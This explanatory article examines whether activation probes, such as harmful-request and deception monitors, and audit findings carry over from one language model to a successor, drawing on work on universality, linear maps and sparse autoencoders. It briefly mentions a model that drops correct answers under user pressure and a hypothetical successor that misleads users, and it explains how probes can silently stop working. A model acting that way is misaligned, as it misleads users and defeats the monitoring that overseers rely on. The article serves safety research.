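# How Similar Two AI Models Must Be for Safety Monitors and Audit Findings to Carry Over

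## The tools that get reused and the four levels of sameness

Companies that deploy large language models run safety tools alongside them. Some tools check only the text that goes in and comes out. Others use the numbers a model computes internally, and these have to be built for a specific model. Developers release new models every few months, so safety teams regularly have to decide whether to trust tools built for an old model on a new one. How far they can trust them depends on how similar the two models are, and in what respect. Researchers call the claim that separately trained networks learn the same internal structure *universality*, but they have meant different things by "the same".

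Suppose a company runs an assistant on model A and plans to replace A with model B. Its safety team has a probe for harmful requests, such as those for working malware. A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's internal numbers as its input. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google runs such probes in its Gemini models. The team also has a probe for deception, meant to flag answers in which the model misleads the user, and an audit report. The auditors concluded that A drops correct answers when users push back, and they traced this behaviour to a particular mechanism inside the model. The team and the auditors did all of this work on A. The developer may have made B by further training or compressing A, which would make B a successor of A, or may have trained B from scratch. Either way, the team can revalidate its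 tools, which means using labelled examples to measure whether they still work on B, but this takes data, computing time and staff.

### What a probe reads

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers, which do further arithmetic on it. The numbers that the model computes along the way for a given input are its activations. Most probes take theirs from the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe as a communication channel between layers. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its own output back into it. At any depth, then, the stream is the sum of the token's starting numbers and everything that earlier layers have added. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from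 the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write this for layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h_0 is the starting list. Attn is the output of a layer's attention heads, which mostly move information between tokens. MLP is the output of the layer's feed-forward block, which transforms the information at a single token. The list has a few hundred entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

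A neuron is a single unit in a feed-forward block. It multiplies each incoming number by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed curve. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, give the example of a neuron in an image-recognition network that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and partly because of them, they often look for features instead. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, often as a direction in the space of activations, meaning a fixed weighted sum of many activations that rises when the property is present. Barez and colleagues also require that strengthening or suppressing a feature change the model's behaviour in the matching way. They treat the idea that features are directions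 as a useful approximation that fails in some cases.

A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a particular computation. The standard example is a pair of attention heads that continue a repeated phrase. A head in an earlier layer records, for each token, which token came just before it. A head in a later layer uses this information to find where the current token last appeared, and raises the probability of the token that followed it there.

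A linear probe looks for one direction. To build it, engineers collect texts that carry labels (harmful or harmless), run them through the model, and record the activations x at a chosen layer. They then fit a list of weights w, with one weight for each entry of x, and a constant b, so that the score

score = w·x + b

comes out high on harmful texts and low on harmless ones. The dot in w·x means that each weight multiplies its own entry and the products are summed. The simplest probe that Kramár and colleagues describe averages w·x over all the tokens of a request before adding b. The monitor raises a flag when the score exceeds a threshold.

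Suppose the stream has only three entries and a request for malware produces x = (2, −1, 0.5). With w = (0.8, −0.4, 1.0) and b = −1.2, the score is 1.6 + 0.4 + 0.5 − 1.2 = 1.3. If the threshold is 1, the monitor flags the request. A question about baking with x = (0.5, 1, 0.5) scores 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7, so the monitor doesn't flag it.

The weights work only in the coordinates in which the engineers fitted them. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with every weight matrix that touches it, without changing the model's behaviour. Rotating the first two coordinates of the example by 90 degrees turns the malware request into (1, 2, 0.5). The old weights now score it 0.8 − 0.8 + 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7, the same as the question about baking, although the rotated model would answer both as before. If the engineers rotate the first two weights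 as well, so that w = (0.4, 0.8, 1.0), the score returns to 1.3.

### Ranking well and flagging well

Engineers choose the threshold separately from the direction, often on separate data. For example, in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) used 40 per cent of their labelled examples to fit the direction and 20 per cent each to choose the layer, set the threshold and run the final test. Setting the threshold also requires a judgement about which errors are worst. Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because real attacks are rare compared with ordinary use. They were far more tolerant of false alarms on harmless questions about computer security, which resemble attacks.

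At a given threshold, a monitor's recall is the share of real cases it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates and lowers neither. Even a small false-positive rate can produce far more false flags than correct ones. If the company's assistant receives a million requests a day and a hundred of them are harmful, a false-positive rate of 1 per cent produces about 10,000 false flags daily, against at most a hundred correct ones.

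Research papers more often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. The AUROC measures only ranking and doesn't involve a threshold, so a monitor with an excellent AUROC can still be useless in operation.

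A uniform shift in scores can cause this. Suppose every request, harmful or harmless, scores 3 points lower on B than on A. The ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but a malware request that scored 1.3 now scores −1.7, and a threshold left at 1 may catch nothing. An upward shift would instead send reviewers too many harmless requests. Resetting the threshold fixes both problems. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) specifies the usual procedure, which is to choose a tolerable false-positive rate, say 1 per cent, score a collection of harmless requests, and put the threshold where only the top 1 per cent of them exceed it. The rate then holds for traffic that resembles the collection, but may not hold for other traffic.

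Setting a new threshold does not help if too many harmless requests score above the harmful ones. If 20 of 1,000 harmless requests score above every harmful request and the other 980 score below every harmful request, the AUROC is 0.98. But a team that accepts at most 1 per cent false positives can flag no more than ten harmless requests, so its threshold has to fall among those top 20, where recall is zero. At 2 per cent, recall would be 100 per cent. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore want evaluators to report recall at a stated low false-positive rate, separately for each type of attack, and to treat AUROC as a supplement.

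### Four levels of sameness

The universality hypothesis in its current form comes from Olah and colleagues: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They offered it as speculation. Their evidence, which they called anecdotal, was that a few simple detectors, such as curve detectors, kept turning up in different image-recognition networks. If the hypothesis were largely false, they wrote, researchers would have to focus on a handful of important models and hope that these stopped changing every year.

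That sentence groups features and circuits together. The later paper *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes universality of implementation, representation, algorithm and function. With small adjustments, these are four levels at which A and B can be the same.

| Level | A and B are the same when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | a single neuron in A responds to the same inputs as a single neuron in B | each has a neuron that responds when the previous token contains a comma |
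| Feature | both represent the same property of the input, whichever neurons carry it | each has a direction for "this request seeks to do harm" |
| Circuit | both reach a result by the same steps, through corresponding components | each continues a repeated phrase with the pair of attention heads described above |
| Behavioural | both give the same outputs for the same inputs | each refuses the same requests |

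Gurnee and colleagues stress that sameness at each of these levels is a matter of degree, and people can disagree about what counts as a match at the feature and circuit levels. Two models might share a feature as the same direction, which an unchanged probe would rely on. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes a looser standard, counting features as shared when some rotation lines up the directions in one model with those in the other. Lan, Torr and colleagues propose a still looser hypothesis in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of features. Lan and colleagues suppose that two models' dictionaries may differ entry by entry while the arrangement of the entries relative to one another stays similar.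 Olah and colleagues noticed early that two detectors can be highly correlated without being the same feature, as with detectors for fur and for dogs' bodies, which will respond to many of the same pictures.

For circuits, *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five ways a component of B might correspond to one in A. It might do the same job, sit at a similar depth, emerge at a similar point in training, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy the same region of weight space. A component's number within its layer doesn't help identify its counterpart. The order of the heads in a layer is arbitrary, so head 1 of layer 3 need not do the same job even in two models with the same design and training data.

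Two models that match at one level in the table may still differ at the next. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows this with a small two-layer linear network, which turns an input x into hidden activations h = W₁x and then into an output y = W₂h. If we replace W₁ by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹, where Q is any invertible matrix, the two changes cancel. Every output stays the same, but the hidden activations change from h to Qh. Braun and colleagues used this freedom to solve a classification task with hidden activations that, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant. Models with the same outputs may also compute them by different steps. For example, two networks that sort lists correctly may use different sorting procedures, a possibility that Gurnee and colleagues use to separate function from algorithm.

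Identical features don't guarantee identical behaviour either. If two networks share W₁ and differ only in W₂, they have identical hidden activations but different outputs. In the company's case, A and B might both clearly represent that a request is meant to do harm, but A might refuse it while B complies. Similarity of circuits is also not simply an intermediate level between similarity of features and similarity of behaviour. Barez and colleagues use the term weak universality for models that share algorithms but encode them in different representations, and strong universality for the further claim that the representations also converge.

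*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) derives functional similarity from representational similarity. This appears to contradict part of the above, mostly because the paper and Braun and colleagues use "functional" differently. The paper uses it to mean what someone could read out of a representation. If two representations preserve the same information about the input, any property computed from the input is available from both. Braun and colleagues mean what the network itself outputs. A probe depends on what information is available, while an auditor's predictions of refusals depend on outputs, so one can carry over between two models when the other doesn't.

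### Four things to reuse

"Reusing the probe" can mean several things, which require different amounts of work on B. Copying the probe takes the least work. The team applies A's weights, and perhaps A's threshold, to B's activations without any change. This is possible only if the two models' residual streams have the same number of entries. Among the models that Lan and colleagues compare, Llama 3-8B has 4,096 and Gemma-2-9B has 3,584, so a probe from one cannot produce a score on the other. When the sizes match, the probe always produces a score, even if that score is meaningless.

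The team can also translate the probe. They run the same texts through both models and use the paired activations to fit an affine map (a linear transformation plus a constant shift) that converts one model's activations into the other's coordinates. Fitting the map requires access to the internals of both models but no new labels. In the three-entry example, this means finding the 90-degree turn. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) instead describes both models' activations in a shared set of coordinates.

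A retrained probe reuses only the recipe: the labelled texts, the choice of layer, the way of combining scores across tokens, the fitting procedure and the rule for setting the threshold. Kramár and colleagues, for example, took activations from a middle layer, trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points, and kept the version with the lowest validation error. The engineers then fit new weights to B's activations. For harmful requests the old labels still apply, because whether a request is harmful doesn't depend on which model receives it. Deception is harder, because a transcript of A misleading a user is not an example of B doing so. The team may have to elicit and label new transcripts from B.

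The company would carry over the audit report's conclusions about A, since the report contains no weights to copy. There are two conclusions here, at different levels: that A gives way under pressure, which is a claim about behaviour, and that a certain mechanism causes this, which is a claim about a circuit. Trott compares the problem to sampling in other sciences, treating a study of one model as a study of a sample, because each model is one instance with a particular design, starting weights and training data. Researchers in psychology can at least say which population they sampled from. Trott finds no agreed way to do this for language models, and so no settled rule for when a circuit found in one should be expected in another.

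## What the mathematics says a transferred probe needs

A translated probe works on model B if engineers can find a suitable map between A's activations and B's. The map may combine all of A's activations, so no single neuron in B has to behave like a neuron in A. Mathematicians have proved that such a map exists under certain conditions, but those conditions don't cover everything a safety monitor needs. Below, a model's *state* is its list of activations for a text at one chosen layer.

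### Translating a probe and a push

Suppose A's state has two entries, a₁ and a₂, and the probe for harmful requests has weights (1, 0), so its score is a₁. Suppose also that B's state for any text is A's state multiplied by the matrix M = [[0, 1], [2, 0]], written row by row. B's state is then (a₂, 2a₁), which is A's state with the entries swapped and a₁ doubled.

A text with the state (3, 1) in A has the state (1, 6) in B. The copied probe (1, 0) gives it a score of 1, which is a₂, the wrong quantity. The translated probe (0, 1/2) gives 3, matching A's score, as it does on every text.

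The general rule follows from one substitution. If B's state is h_B = M h_A, then h_A = M⁻¹h_B, and A's score can be rewritten in terms of B's state:

w·h_A = w·(M⁻¹h_B) = (M⁻ᵀw)·h_B

The engineers transfer the probe w by multiplying it by M⁻ᵀ, the inverse of the map M with its rows and columns exchanged. If the map also adds a constant shift b, they subtract (M⁻ᵀw)·b from the probe's constant.

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations while it runs. A steering direction follows a different rule. Adding δ to A's state changes the corresponding state in B from M h_A + b to M(h_A + δ) + b. The shift b cancels when we subtract one from the other, so the matching direction in B is Mδ.

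In the example, the probe and a displacement of (1, 0) become (0, 1/2) and (0, 2), which differ only in length. Usually they also point in different directions. With M = [[1, 1], [1, 2]], B's state is (a₁ + a₂, a₁ + 2a₂), and neither entry matches an entry of A's state. The translated probe is (2, −1), because 2(a₁ + a₂) − (a₁ + 2a₂) = a₁. The translated displacement is (1, 1), about 72 degrees away from the probe. Adding it to B's state raises the translated probe's score by 1, just as adding (1, 0) did in A. Adding the probe's direction (2, −1) to B's state instead would have the same effect as adding (5, −3) in A, which changes the second quantity as well as the first.

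Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, use both rules to carry directions between language models. When the two states differ in length, M has no inverse, so they fit a second map from B to A and use its transpose to carry the probe. They note that the two rules give the same vector when the map is a pure rotation.

### When equal outputs force matching states

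These rules are useful only if a map exists. Lee and Kondor (2026) prove in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that one exists at the final layer if two models give identical outputs and meet a few other conditions.

In its last step, a language model multiplies its final state by a readout matrix, which has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. Each row produces one token's score, and the model converts the scores into next-token probabilities. Each row is therefore a linear probe that training has fitted to predict a particular token.

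Lee and Kondor assume that both models work this way, with states of the same length d and no added constants. They also assume that each readout matrix has rank d, so any change to the state alters at least one token's score, and that A's states on the compared texts span all d dimensions. If the two models then give every token the same score on every compared text, exactly one invertible matrix M turns A's final states into B's, and M⁻ᵀ turns A's readout rows into B's.

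The proof treats the readout rows as a set of shared measurements. Choose d tokens whose rows in A are linearly independent. The spanning condition ensures that the same tokens' rows in B are independent too. Stack the chosen rows into square matrices L_A and L_B. Equal scores mean that L_B h_B = L_A h_A for every text, and L_B has an inverse, so

h_B = L_B⁻¹ L_A h_A

The matrix L_B⁻¹L_A doesn't depend on the text, so it is the M we wanted. In the two-number example, suppose two tokens have the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) in A, and (0, 1/2) and (1, 0) in B. Computing L_B⁻¹L_A gives back [[0, 1], [2, 0]].

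Real models differ from this setting in two small ways. Equal probabilities don't imply equal scores, because adding the same number to every token's score leaves the probabilities unchanged. This allows a common shift in the readout rows, but the states are still related linearly. If the readout also adds a constant to each score, these constants can offset a common shift in the states, and the relation becomes affine.

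*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) drops the rank and spanning conditions and allows the two states to differ in length. Its conclusion is therefore weaker, because an invertible linear map relates only the parts of the states that affect the outputs. The remaining parts can differ arbitrarily, so a linear probe that relies on them may work in one model and fail in another with identical outputs.

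They also prove that, under suitable conditions, either all models with the same outputs have a given linear property or none do. But their definition of probing is narrower than the usual one. For the question "Is the text written in English?", a model passes their test if a linear function of its internal state for the text gives the probabilities of "yes" and "no" that the model would produce with the question appended. The guarantee therefore covers only probes that predict the model's own answers. This limits its use for deception probes, which a safety team needs most when those answers are unreliable.

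Lee and Kondor also ask which kinds of probe keep their form under every affine change of coordinates. They prove that, among families of continuous scoring functions built from a finite number of weighted terms, only polynomials up to a fixed degree do. Linear probes are the simplest useful case. A probe restricted to a few chosen entries of the state, or to a few products of entries, doesn't keep its form. In a test with artificial 64-entry states and 20 random affine changes, a full quadratic probe translated by formula reproduced its old scores almost exactly. A probe limited to 50 terms chosen in the old coordinates did far worse than predicting the average.

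### Aligning only what the probes respond to

A monitor uses a small part of the state. Suppose the company has k probes on A. Moving the state along some directions changes none of the k scores, so those directions are invisible to the probes. Lee and Kondor treat states that differ only along invisible directions as the same point, and call the resulting smaller space the *probe-visible quotient*. For example, if A's state has three entries and the probes read only the first two, then (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 9) are the same point.

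The second theorem applies to two models, each with a set of linear probes. If weighted sums of each model's probes can reproduce the other's probe scores on every text, a one-to-one linear map matches the two probe-visible quotients. The models' state vectors can have different lengths, and the parts of the states that the probes ignore can be unrelated.

This removes the need to align everything, but it makes the strong assumption that B has a linear direction for each property. The company's safety team wants to know whether B has such a direction for deception. The theorem can't prove that a property that exists in A also exists in B.

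A team may also want to carry over a probe that was not in the original set. To measure how well the set covers it, Lee and Kondor split the new probe's weights u into a part u∥ that is a weighted sum of the old probes and a part at right angles to all of them. The *in-span fraction* is

|u∥|² / |u|²

A value of 1 means the old probes cover the new one completely. If the old probes read the first two of three entries and the new one is (0.6, 0, 0.8), the fraction is 0.36. Lee and Kondor computed the fraction for real probes, using a set of eight old ones, six for categories of harm, one for toxicity and one for sentiment. The fraction was 0.014 for a new probe for privacy violations and 0.124 for one for harmful content in general. So a probe for a closely related safety topic can still lie mostly outside what the old probes cover.

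Values between 0 and 1 need careful interpretation because the fraction depends on lengths, which an affine map can change. If we multiply the third entry of every state in the example by ten, the new probe becomes (0.6, 0, 0.08). Its scores stay the same, but its in-span fraction rises from 0.36 to 0.98. Only whether the fraction is exactly 1 or less than 1 stays the same in all coordinates. In Lee and Kondor's transfer experiments, some probes with low fractions still carried over because their properties were correlated with ones in the set.

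When the two sets of probes agree only approximately, the error in the matched coordinates is at most the mismatch in scores divided by the smallest nonzero singular value of A's set. This number is small when some probes are near-duplicates, so adding a slightly different toxicity probe can make the guarantee worse. Lee and Kondor also derive a bound on how often the translated probe lands on the other side of the threshold. For any margin γ, the share of texts on which this happens is at most

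(share of texts scoring within γ of the threshold) + (typical score error / γ)²

where the typical score error is the root-mean-square bound on the difference between the two probes' scores. Suppose this error is 0.1, γ is 0.5, and 3 per cent of requests score within 0.5 of the threshold. The bound is 3 + 4 = 7 per cent. For a company with a million requests a day and a hundred harmful ones, that permits 70,000 changed decisions, which could include every harmful request. A guarantee averaged over all traffic says little about recall on rare cases.

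### Nearly equal outputs

Two separately trained models never have exactly equal outputs, so Lee and Kondor give an approximate version of their first theorem. If the two models' lists of token scores differ by ε (root mean square over the compared texts), then a linear map takes A's final states to within ε/σ of B's. Here σ is the smallest singular value of B's readout matrix, which is the smallest change in scores that a change of length 1 in B's final state can cause. With ε = 1 and σ = 10, A's mapped states are within 0.1 of B's. With σ = 0.1, the bound is 10, which may be too loose to be useful.

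The theorem requires the scores to be close, but researchers more often compare probabilities, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This measure averages the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities, weighting each token by its probability under the first model. Disagreements about tokens that are very unlikely under the first model therefore hardly affect the result.

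Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily close to zero even when no linear map relates their final states.

Their counterexample is easiest to picture with a classifier whose final states have two entries. Each label's readout row points in its own direction, and the states for inputs with that label cluster around it. A second model uses the same directions but assigns them to different labels, so clusters that were neighbours in the first model are far apart. While the readout rows are short, each model gives some probability to neighbouring labels, and the outputs differ. As the rows get longer, both models become almost certain of the same label and their outputs converge, but the clusters don't move. When Nielsen and colleagues increased the row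 length from 3 to 18 in a simulation, the KL divergence between the outputs fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when a linear map relates the two sets of states exactly, never rose above 0.001.

A probe that groups several labels depends on how the clusters are arranged. If the clusters form a ring in a plane, a straight line can separate two neighbouring clusters from the rest, but not two on opposite sides. A linear probe for "vehicle" could therefore work in one model and fail in the other, even after retraining. This obstacle is less likely in larger states, because the extra dimensions leave more room to separate the clusters.

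The same paper gives an example from ordinary training. In one image classifier, the cluster of trucks lay between automobiles and ships, but in a second training run it lay between automobiles and horses. The two models had nearly the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but the mean canonical correlation between their states was only 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the theorem because the states had only two entries and the models' outputs were not close (the KL divergence was about 1.1).

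Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter distance between output distributions that does bound the difference between states. The bound is informative only when the distance is below 1/(2d), where d is the number of entries in the state. For a state with 4,096 entries, the threshold is 1/8,192. Their image classifiers were too far apart for the bound to be informative.

A follow-up paper, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), gives a more practical answer. It measures the root-mean-square difference between the two models' token scores, after centring each list of scores on zero. It proves that when this distance is small enough, the final states are close to linearly related. It also proves that if a property is linearly readable in A, some linear probe on B recovers it with an error limited by the squared distance.

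A small KL divergence does imply a small score distance if no token's probability falls below some floor τ. The squared score distance is then at most 4(ln τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the factor is at least 23 million. The bound therefore guarantees a squared score distance below 1 only if the KL divergence is under about 0.00000004.

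Nielsen and colleagues tested the difference on distillation, a common way to make smaller successors by training a student model to imitate a teacher's outputs. The teacher classified pictures of birds into 33 classes, and its ten-entry final state also encoded attributes such as crest colour. One group of students learned to minimise the KL divergence from the teacher. Two others learned to match its scores, one using absolute differences and the other squared differences. The researchers then measured how well linear classifiers could recover the attributes from each model's final state.

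| Model | Accuracy on bird class | Accuracy on attribute | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Students trained on KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Students trained on scores, absolute difference | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Students trained on scores, squared difference | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

Guessing would get about 0.03 of the attributes right. The KL students named the birds slightly better than their teacher but had lost almost everything else that a linear classifier could read from the teacher's final state. A company that compared only accuracy would not notice that a probe had stopped working. The experiment doesn't cleanly separate the two measures of closeness, though, because the students that matched scores were also closer to the teacher in KL divergence. Nielsen and colleagues have not yet repeated it with language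 models.

These counterexamples show what can happen, but not how often. Researchers have often found roughly linear relations between separately trained networks, including ones trained in the usual way. In the 2025 paper, Nielsen and colleagues found that wider networks learned more similar states on an artificial task. Training may favour similar solutions for reasons the theorems don't explain.

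### Middle layers and changed behaviour

Lee and Kondor's theorem about probe-visible quotients holds at any layer, but it assumes that both models have probes there that give the same scores. The results above that infer matching states from equal or nearly equal outputs cover only the final layer. The inference works there because the final state passes through a linear readout whose results anyone can compare. It fails for the Gemini probes of Kramár and colleagues, which read a middle layer, because the many later layers can undo almost any rearrangement of the middle state.

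In the linear networks of Braun and colleagues, an invertible matrix relates the two sets of hidden activations, so a translated probe can still work. In networks with nonlinear layers, the activations can also differ in nonlinear ways. Suppose A's middle state is (a₁, a₂), B's is (a₁, a₂ + a₁²), and B's later layers subtract a₁². The two models can have identical outputs, but if a₁ and a₂ vary independently, no linear probe on B gives the score a₂ on every text, though a quadratic probe would. Lee and Kondor suggest that middle layers may need richer families of probes for this sort of reason, and they leave the question to future work. Nielsen and colleagues describe identifying middle-layer states from outputs as an open problem.

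The other difficulty is that a company replaces A with B to get different behaviour. Lee and Kondor's theorem requires equal scores only on the texts being compared, so one could in principle apply it to a collection on which the models agree, but the resulting map would be guaranteed only for that collection. If B misleads users in a situation where A was honest, their outputs differ there, so the theorem does not cover such cases, which a deception probe is meant to catch.

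Both models must also have the same vocabulary, and models from different developers often don't. Marconato and colleagues expect a version of their result to hold for the tokens two vocabularies share, but have not proved it.

### Consequences for the unit and feature levels

A translated probe does not require the two models' neurons to match. Matching neurons would make translation easier, since the engineers would only have to reorder and rescale the weights, as in the first example. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) proves that two networks with equal outputs have the same hidden neurons, up to their order and a positive scale factor, if the networks share a design, their neurons replace negative totals with zero, and their weights meet certain conditions.

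The conditions matter even in tiny networks. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) describes two networks that each have two such neurons, with incoming weights 1 and 2. The outgoing weights are 1 and 1 in the first network and 1.5 and 0.75 in the second. Both networks output 3x for a positive input x. The neurons contribute x and 2x in the first network and 1.5x each in the second, so no reordering or rescaling turns one network into the other.

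*The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that a deeper network can also fail to determine its neurons, even when every pair of consecutive layers determines its own. In the construction, the earlier layers produce only a limited range of values, and the third layer's neurons never reach zero on that range. Those neurons behave linearly, so the next layer can compensate if they are mixed together.

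At the feature level, a linear probe transfers only if B has a direction at the chosen layer that gives nearly the same scores as A's probe on the texts the monitor will be used on. This direction can differ from A's, the other features can differ freely, and the two models don't have to compute the property with the same circuit. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* requires the features to line up under a rotation, but the probe doesn't need this, because an affine map can stretch the space as well as rotate it. Similar outputs don't guarantee that B has such a direction, even at the final layer, so this has to be measured.

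## Comparisons of neurons and learned features across models

Researchers have run the same text through pairs of models and compared the activations to find matching single neurons or matching features extracted by sparse autoencoders. These studies measure how much of one model's internal structure has a counterpart in the other, but they don't transfer probes or other tools between the models.

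### Matching single neurons

Gurnee and colleagues searched for matching neurons across five versions of GPT-2, an early language model. The versions shared a design and training data and differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. This similarity should have made matches easier to find. They ran 100 million tokens through all five models. For each neuron in the first model, they found the neuron in each other model whose activations correlated most strongly with its own.

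The best of tens of thousands of candidates can correlate fairly well by accident. To allow for this, they repeated the search with random mixtures of neurons in place of the second model's real neurons, and subtracted the result:

excess correlation = best correlation with a real neuron − best correlation with a random mixture

A neuron counted as universal if its best match exceeded the baseline by more than 0.5, averaged over the four other models. A neuron with a typical best match of 0.8 and a baseline of 0.2 would pass. In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or about 1.3 per cent. The share was 4.16 per cent in the small GPT-2 and 1.26 per cent in Pythia-160M, a small model from another family.

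These percentages depend heavily on the cut-off, and Gurnee and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose it. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) applied nearly the same method to five small GPT-2 models at three points in training, using 5 million tokens.

| Point in training | Universal at a cut-off of 0.4 | Universal at a cut-off of 0.5 | Universal at a cut-off of 0.6 |
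|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 steps | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 steps | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 steps | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Most of the universal neurons had appeared by the first checkpoint, a quarter of the way through training. More than 80 per cent of them were still universal at the next checkpoint, and in the last two layers more than 90 per cent were. This measure shows only whether a neuron still has a close match in another model, not whether it still responds to the same inputs as before.

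The universal neurons that Gurnee and colleagues examined usually had clear meanings, many of them simple. The most common type responds to one word or part of a word. For 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, the researchers found a universal neuron that responds to the letter and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. Other neurons respond to the previous token, the position in the text, or grammatical properties such as negation. Some respond to topics, such as medicine or places in Canada. None of these types represents anything close to the concept of a request that seeks to do harm or an answer that misleads the user.

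The low counts don't rule out translating a probe, since the map can combine many neurons.

### What a correlation leaves out

Rare inputs have very little effect on a correlation computed over ordinary text. Suppose a neuron in model A is on for 10,000 tokens out of a million, and a neuron in model B is on for the same 10,000 and for 100 more, all of them in requests for malware. If each neuron is either on or off, the correlation is 0.995, even though only B's neuron responds to malware. Gurnee and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why one model often contains several universal neurons that look like duplicates. These neurons may respond to the same common features but to different rare ones.

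Correlation also measures only when neurons activate, not what they do to the output. In the later layers, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that raise the probability of a set of tokens, such as years, and others that lower it. The suppressing neurons were most active when the next token belonged to the set they suppress. A neuron that promotes years and one that suppresses them could therefore activate on much the same text, and matching by activation alone might pair them.

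Gurnee and colleagues studied what the neurons do by examining their outgoing weights and then setting some activations by hand. Neuron 945 in layer 23 of one medium-sized GPT-2 had unusually large weights but almost no direct effect on any token's score. It adds to the residual stream in directions that the readout barely uses. But the model rescales the whole stream to a standard size before the readout, so a large addition in those directions shrinks everything else. This brings the token scores closer together and makes the model less certain. The researchers also found neurons with this function in a small GPT-2 by looking for the same pattern in the weights.

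Nandan and colleagues tested how much neurons matter by setting their outputs to zero. Removing the universal neurons changed the predictions substantially, while removing all the others, about 95 per cent of the total, changed them very little. The contrast is surprisingly sharp, but it comes only from small models. The effect was by far the largest in the first layer. Gurnee and colleagues found most of the neurons for particular words in the first two layers, and later layers build on that information, so damage to the early layers spreads. The experiment is good evidence that universal neurons matter to GPT-2's predictions. But Nandan and colleagues removed them as a group within each model, so it doesn't show that two matched neurons have the same function.

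### How a sparse autoencoder builds its dictionary

Because so few neurons match, researchers have also compared features. They usually extract these with a sparse autoencoder, which has two steps. The first turns a model's activations h into a much longer list z, and the second uses z to rebuild the activations:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function σ sets most of z to zero, for example by keeping only the 64 largest entries. Training adjusts the weights to make the reconstruction ĥ as close to h as possible, sometimes with a penalty for using too many entries. Each entry of z has its own direction in activation space, given by one column of W_dec, and these directions make up the dictionary. Researchers work out what an entry represents by reading the texts that activate it.

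The best dictionary need not be unique. For example, a dictionary containing (1, 0) and (1, 1) rebuilds the state (3, 1) as 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1), while one containing (1, 0) and (0, 1) rebuilds it as 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1). Both reconstructions are exact and use two entries, but the dictionaries share only one direction.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how many features two autoencoders share when only their random seeds differ. They trained both on the same layer of Pythia-160M, with the same data in the same order. Because features are numbered arbitrarily, they used an algorithm to find the best one-to-one pairing. They counted a feature as shared if its incoming and outgoing weights both gave the same match, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This threshold is fairly loose, allowing an angle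 of up to about 46 degrees, yet the two autoencoders shared only 42 per cent of their features. For a larger autoencoder on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30 per cent.

Some of the unshared entries were meaningful. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its assigned partner in the other dictionary responded to fragments of longer words. With nine training runs, about 35 per cent of the entries in a typical dictionary still appeared in no other. The overlap depends on the method. Earlier studies found more than 90 per cent overlap in GPT-2 with smaller dictionaries and a different σ, and Paulo and Belrose also found that longer training increased the overlap.

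Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a less pessimistic account in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each dictionary entry reappeared in the others. Entries reappeared about 75 per cent of the time on average, but most did so either nearly always or almost never. The unstable ones mostly responded to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation. Deleting them harmed the model's predictions much less than deleting stable entries, even when the researchers deleted four times as many to compensate for how rarely they activate. The unstable entries from different runs also covered roughly the same region of activation space, much as the two dictionaries for (3, 1) cover the same plane.

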